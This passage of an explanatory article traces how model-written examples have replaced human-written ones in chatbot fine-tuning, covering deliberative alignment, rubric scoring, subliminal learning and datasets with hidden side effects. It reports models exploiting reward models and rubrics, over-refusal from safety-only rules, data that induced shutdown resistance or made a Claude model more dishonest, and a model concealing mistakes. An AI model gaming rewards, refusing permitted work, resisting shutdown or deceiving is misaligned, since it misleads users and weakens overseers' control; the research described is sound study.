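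A weaker model can also write useful examples. In the *Nemotron-4 340B Technical Report* (2024), NVIDIA describes using Mixtral, a smaller model, to write the first round of data. The model trained on this data surpassed Mixtral, then wrote the next round. Because the new model started from a better base model, this result fits the idea that example answers mostly bring out abilities the base model already has.

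### Reasoning over a written policy

OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) describes a method that also teaches the model the text of the rules:

1. OpenAI trains a reasoning model to be helpful, without any safety data.
2. It puts the relevant part of its safety policy in the system prompt, and the model writes out its reasoning and an answer.
3. A reward model with access to the policy filters out poor examples.
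4. OpenAI removes the policy from the prompts and fine-tunes the model on the reasoning and answers.
5. Reinforcement learning continues the training, using the same reward model.

Removing the policy from the prompt in step 4 forces the model to learn it. Suppose the reasoning quotes a rule, and the model gives the next word of that rule a probability of 0.90 with the policy in the prompt and 0.01 without it. Removing the policy raises the loss on that word from 0.11 to 4.61, and training can reduce it only by storing something about the rule in the model's parameters. In Constitutional AI, the principles help produce and judge the answers, but the model never trains on their text.

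*STAR-S* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested how much of the effect of safety rules remained after they were removed from a model's prompt. Without the rules, a 14-billion-parameter model gave harmless replies to 21.9% of prompts designed to get around refusals, averaged over six tests. With the rules in its prompt, it scored 84.4%. After fine-tuning on examples it had written with the rules in its prompt, it scored 81.1% without them. Having the model correct flawed reasoning and repeating the process raised this to 93.6%. Fine-tuning on a public set of 1,000 examples written by DeepSeek-R1 gave only 56.6%, but that set was smaller and used different prompts, so the comparison doesn't show that models learn better from their own writing.

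### How far the replacement has gone

Human-written answers were already a small minority in one major training set by 2024. The table gives what three technical reports disclose.

| Model | Who wrote the examples | What people supplied |
|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-4 340B (2024) | Models wrote over 98% of the fine-tuning and preference data | About 10,000 items for fine-tuning and 10,000 for preference training |
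| Olmo 3 Think 7B (2025) | Models wrote most of the answers to about 2.27 million prompts | Many of the prompts |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra (2026) | Models from several developers wrote millions of answers; NVIDIA gives no overall share | Many of the prompts, some hard search tasks, conversation strategies and spot checks |

Olmo 3's developers took 6,800 prompts from OpenAssistant and had DeepSeek R1 write new answers to replace the volunteers'. In the version of Olmo 3 without long reasoning, OpenAssistant supplied 7,132 of about 2.1 million examples, according to *Alignment Pretraining* (2026). Even if all of these kept their human answers, they would make up only a third of one per cent of the total. The recipe in *It's All Training* (2026) is fully synthetic.

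These percentages understate people's influence. NVIDIA used 10,000 human preference annotations to train the reward model that filtered Nemotron-4's synthetic conversations, so a small number of human judgements affected almost everything the model imitated.

The figures also may not apply to the leading chatbots. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have published no comparable breakdown for their best models, and they can afford far more expert writing than a research institute. According to The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026), Mercor pays its 30,000 contractors more than $4 million a day, or about $133 each.

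### From answers to scoring criteria

Much of that money pays for work other than writing answers. A computer can test code but not a financial analysis or an advertisement, so AI companies pay professionals to write down what makes such work good, according to Josh Dzieza's *You Could Be Next* (2026), a report for The Verge and New York Magazine. Advisor Perspectives' *Some AI Gig Workers Make $1,000 an Hour. Can That Last?* (2026) compares this to designing the bar exam for lawyers.

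The question about the "anxiety lump" shows the difference. In 2022, a contractor answered it in two sentences, and the model learned to imitate them, including the mistake about the vagus nerve. Today, a doctor might instead write a rubric. Here is an invented one:

| Criterion | Points |
|---|---|
| Links the feeling to muscle tension under stress | 3 |
| Says that chest pain or trouble breathing needs prompt medical attention | 3 |
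| Uses words a general reader would know | 2 |
| Says that the vagus nerve speeds up the heart | −4 |

The model writes several answers, and another model scores them. An answer that meets the first three criteria and avoids the error gets 8 points. One that leaves out the medical advice gets 5. One like the contractor's, which mentions tension but uses technical terms and makes the mistake about the nerve, gets −1. Olmo 3's reinforcement learning subtracts the average score for the prompt, here 4, from each score. The three answers would count as +4, +1 and −5, so training would make the first two more likely and the third less likely.

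The doctor's criteria can now score any number of answers, however they are worded. But a bad criterion affects every score, and the model gets no credit for a good quality the doctor forgot to list. The model may also learn to meet the criteria without being useful, for example by adding a warning about chest pain to every answer about stress. NVIDIA's researchers report that larger models increasingly exploit weaknesses in the reward models that score them.

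People also write the problems. Vendors want tasks that current models fail, which workers call "stumpers", and these are becoming harder to find. A linguist told The Information (*Mercor's Fast Growth Relies on Biggest AI Companies, Documents Show*) that they could write three or four a week for OpenAI's o3 but only one or two for GPT-5. Dzieza describes projects that now simulate whole workplaces, with teams of professionals role-playing a company for days and producing a hundred or more files, such as the records of an imaginary mining firm that is considering data centres. Other workers then write tasks that a model must solve using those files.

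### Comparing people and models as writers

Models write examples far more cheaply than people do. At 15 minutes each, 2.27 million answers would take people about 567,000 hours to write. In early December 2026, advertised pay for experts in law, medicine and finance ranged from $24 to $300 an hour, according to AITraining.jobs' *The AI Training Rate Card*. At those rates, the answers would cost between $14 million and $170 million. Even in 2024, *ALMA* came close to the scores of Meta's Llama 3 chatbot with fewer than 10,000 human-labelled examples, less than 1% of the usual amount. However, other models graded the answers and might have missed the same errors as the model that wrote them.

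It is harder to tell whether examples from people or models give better results, because few experiments change only the writer. For judgements of harm, Bai and colleagues came closest to such a comparison, since all their reinforcement learning runs used the same prompts. Contractors found that, at a given level of helpfulness, the model trained on model judgements was less harmful than the one trained on human judgements.

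But the comparison put the human judgements at a disadvantage. Anthropic had collected them by asking people to choose the more harmless answer, which rewarded evasive replies. In the final test, it told contractors to prefer answers that explained their objection. The winning model had also been trained on the revised answers first, while the other model had started from a base model. The result shows that a model can apply new instructions without another round of human labelling, but it doesn't show that people are worse at judging harm.

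*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) instead compared two versions of the same documents. Further training raised a model's average benchmark score from 0.373 to 0.440 with the original web text and to 0.441 with model-written question-and-answer versions. This was midtraining, so it is only indirect evidence about example answers. Ren and colleagues compared human and model solutions to the same mathematics problems, but the model solutions were much longer. None of these experiments shows how changing only who wrote the demonstrations would affect a chatbot.

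A model can apply the same policy to every prompt, which should make its answers more consistent than those of 40 contractors. But a flaw in the writing model's prompt can affect every example, whereas one contractor in 40 who misreads the instructions affects only about a fortieth of the data. Wu and colleagues, for example, found that prompts containing only safety rules made their models refuse too much, so they added rules about being helpful.

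Lack of variety is a weakness of synthetic data. NVIDIA found that Mixtral's answers to model-written prompts scored higher for helpfulness than its answers to real users' prompts, probably because the model-written prompts were easier. Bai and colleagues found that overtrained models added stock reassurances, such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for", to most replies to provocative prompts. Developers try to add variety by using several models to write the examples and by starting from real users' questions.

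Data vendors often warn of "model collapse", in which models get worse when they train on other models' output. They have a commercial reason to emphasise this, since they sell human work. Olmo 3 and the Nemotron models show that training mostly on synthetic answers can produce capable models, at least when people supply many of the prompts and developers filter the answers. These models don't show what would happen after many generations without those checks.

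Synthetic data are easier to trace than the work of contractors who secretly use a chatbot, but another company's terms may apply to them. According to *EngGPT2* (2026), anyone who distributes a model trained on one of NVIDIA's synthetic datasets must follow the Qwen and DeepSeek licences, because those models helped write the dataset. Responsibility for a bad answer is also harder to assign when one company built the model that wrote it, another wrote that model's instructions and a third trained on the result.

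### Traits that pass through harmless-looking data

A model that writes training examples can pass on traits that nobody can see in them. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues told one model, the teacher, that it was obsessed with something such as cats, then had it continue sequences of numbers. They fine-tuned a second model, the student, on the numbers alone. The student sometimes acquired the obsession and named the cat as its favourite animal, although the data never mentioned animals. The researchers called this subliminal learning.

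The effect depends heavily on the teacher and student starting from the same base model, or from very similar ones. A short calculation suggests why. Suppose both start with the same parameters, and a little training changes the teacher's by d. On any prompt, the teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by about Jd, where J describes how the outputs respond to each parameter. If the student takes one small step to reduce the squared difference, its parameters move in the direction JᵀJd. The overlap between this step and the teacher's change is

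dᵀJᵀJd = |Jd|²

which is never negative. Copying the teacher on any subject, including number sequences, therefore tends to move the student towards the teacher's other traits as well. If the two started from different models, d has no corresponding meaning in the student, and the guarantee disappears. The result also says nothing about how large the effect will be, and it applies less directly when the teacher's trait comes from a prompt.

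Cloud and colleagues found the effect reliably in GPT-4o and the GPT-4.1 models, and also in Qwen2.5-7B. Other researchers found it in a small Gemma model. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) argues that it results from LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains only a small set of added parameters. If so, developers who update every parameter face much less risk. Outsiders can't easily check whether LoRA explains the GPT results, because OpenAI doesn't disclose how its fine-tuning service works.

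Olmo 3 learned mostly from models built on different base models, so it was probably at low risk of subliminal learning. The risk is greater when a model writes its own training data, as in Constitutional AI and deliberative alignment. Filters that remove visible signs of a trait would not reliably prevent subliminal learning.

Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues (2026), in *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects*, studied the broader danger that ordinary-looking examples can cause unrelated behaviour. They chose eight behaviours, such as resisting shutdown or recommending self-harm, and searched for datasets that would produce them. In one method, one model wrote short descriptions of possible datasets and another turned each description into about 150 questions and answers. The researchers fine-tuned a small Qwen model on these datasets. They kept the descriptions that produced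 the behaviour and that other models rated as natural and harmless, had a model alter them slightly, and repeated the process.

The search produced 6,575 datasets, many of which also worked on models of other families and sizes. When machine learning researchers read a sample and tried to identify a behaviour each dataset would cause, they were right 63% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A leading AI model was right 86% of the time.

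This is strong evidence that reading the data isn't enough to rule out side effects. It doesn't show how common they are in practice, because the researchers deliberately searched for side effects. The threshold was also fairly low, since a dataset could qualify if the behaviour became measurably more common than before training and appeared in at least three test answers.

Most of this also differs from subliminal learning. Two of the four search methods used a teacher with a hidden trait, and these worked better for preferences than for more open-ended behaviour. The other two changed the content of the examples, so a developer can't avoid the problem simply by choosing an unrelated model to write them. People could also write such data by accident. Ye and colleagues cite a business-skills dataset used to train Claude Opus 4.7. Anthropic found only after releasing the model that this data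 had made it more dishonest. The safest check is to train a model on new data and test its behaviour broadly before release.

### Who now decides on values

When a model writes the examples, the people who write its instructions have more influence. Bai and colleagues admit that they chose their 16 principles in a fairly ad hoc way for research, and say that a larger group of stakeholders should redevelop them. Rules also spread between developers. For example, Wu and colleagues in Harbin, China, based their five safety rules on OpenAI's specifications.

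No set of rules covers every case. Many of the remaining cases used to depend on contractors' judgment and now depend on the model that writes the examples. Choosing that model and deciding which of its answers to discard are therefore partly choices about values. Olmo 3's developers made a political decision during data cleaning when they removed examples whose reasoning reflected "Chinese political values" too often.

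In *On Deliberative Alignment*, Zvi Mowshowitz distinguishes getting a model to follow rules from choosing rules that people would want it to follow. OpenAI's good results on refusals concern only whether the model follows its rules. Mowshowitz also worries that a model which judges its own answers during training could entrench a mistake in its starting values. People check the results afterwards, but they may miss a mistake that the model conceals or that they share.

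Written rules are easier to inspect and correct than the habits of 40 contractors. Bai and colleagues wanted to avoid collecting new human labels whenever they changed their aims. This also lets a few people change a chatbot's answers on a moral question by editing a paragraph and regenerating the examples, without persuading a team of writers.
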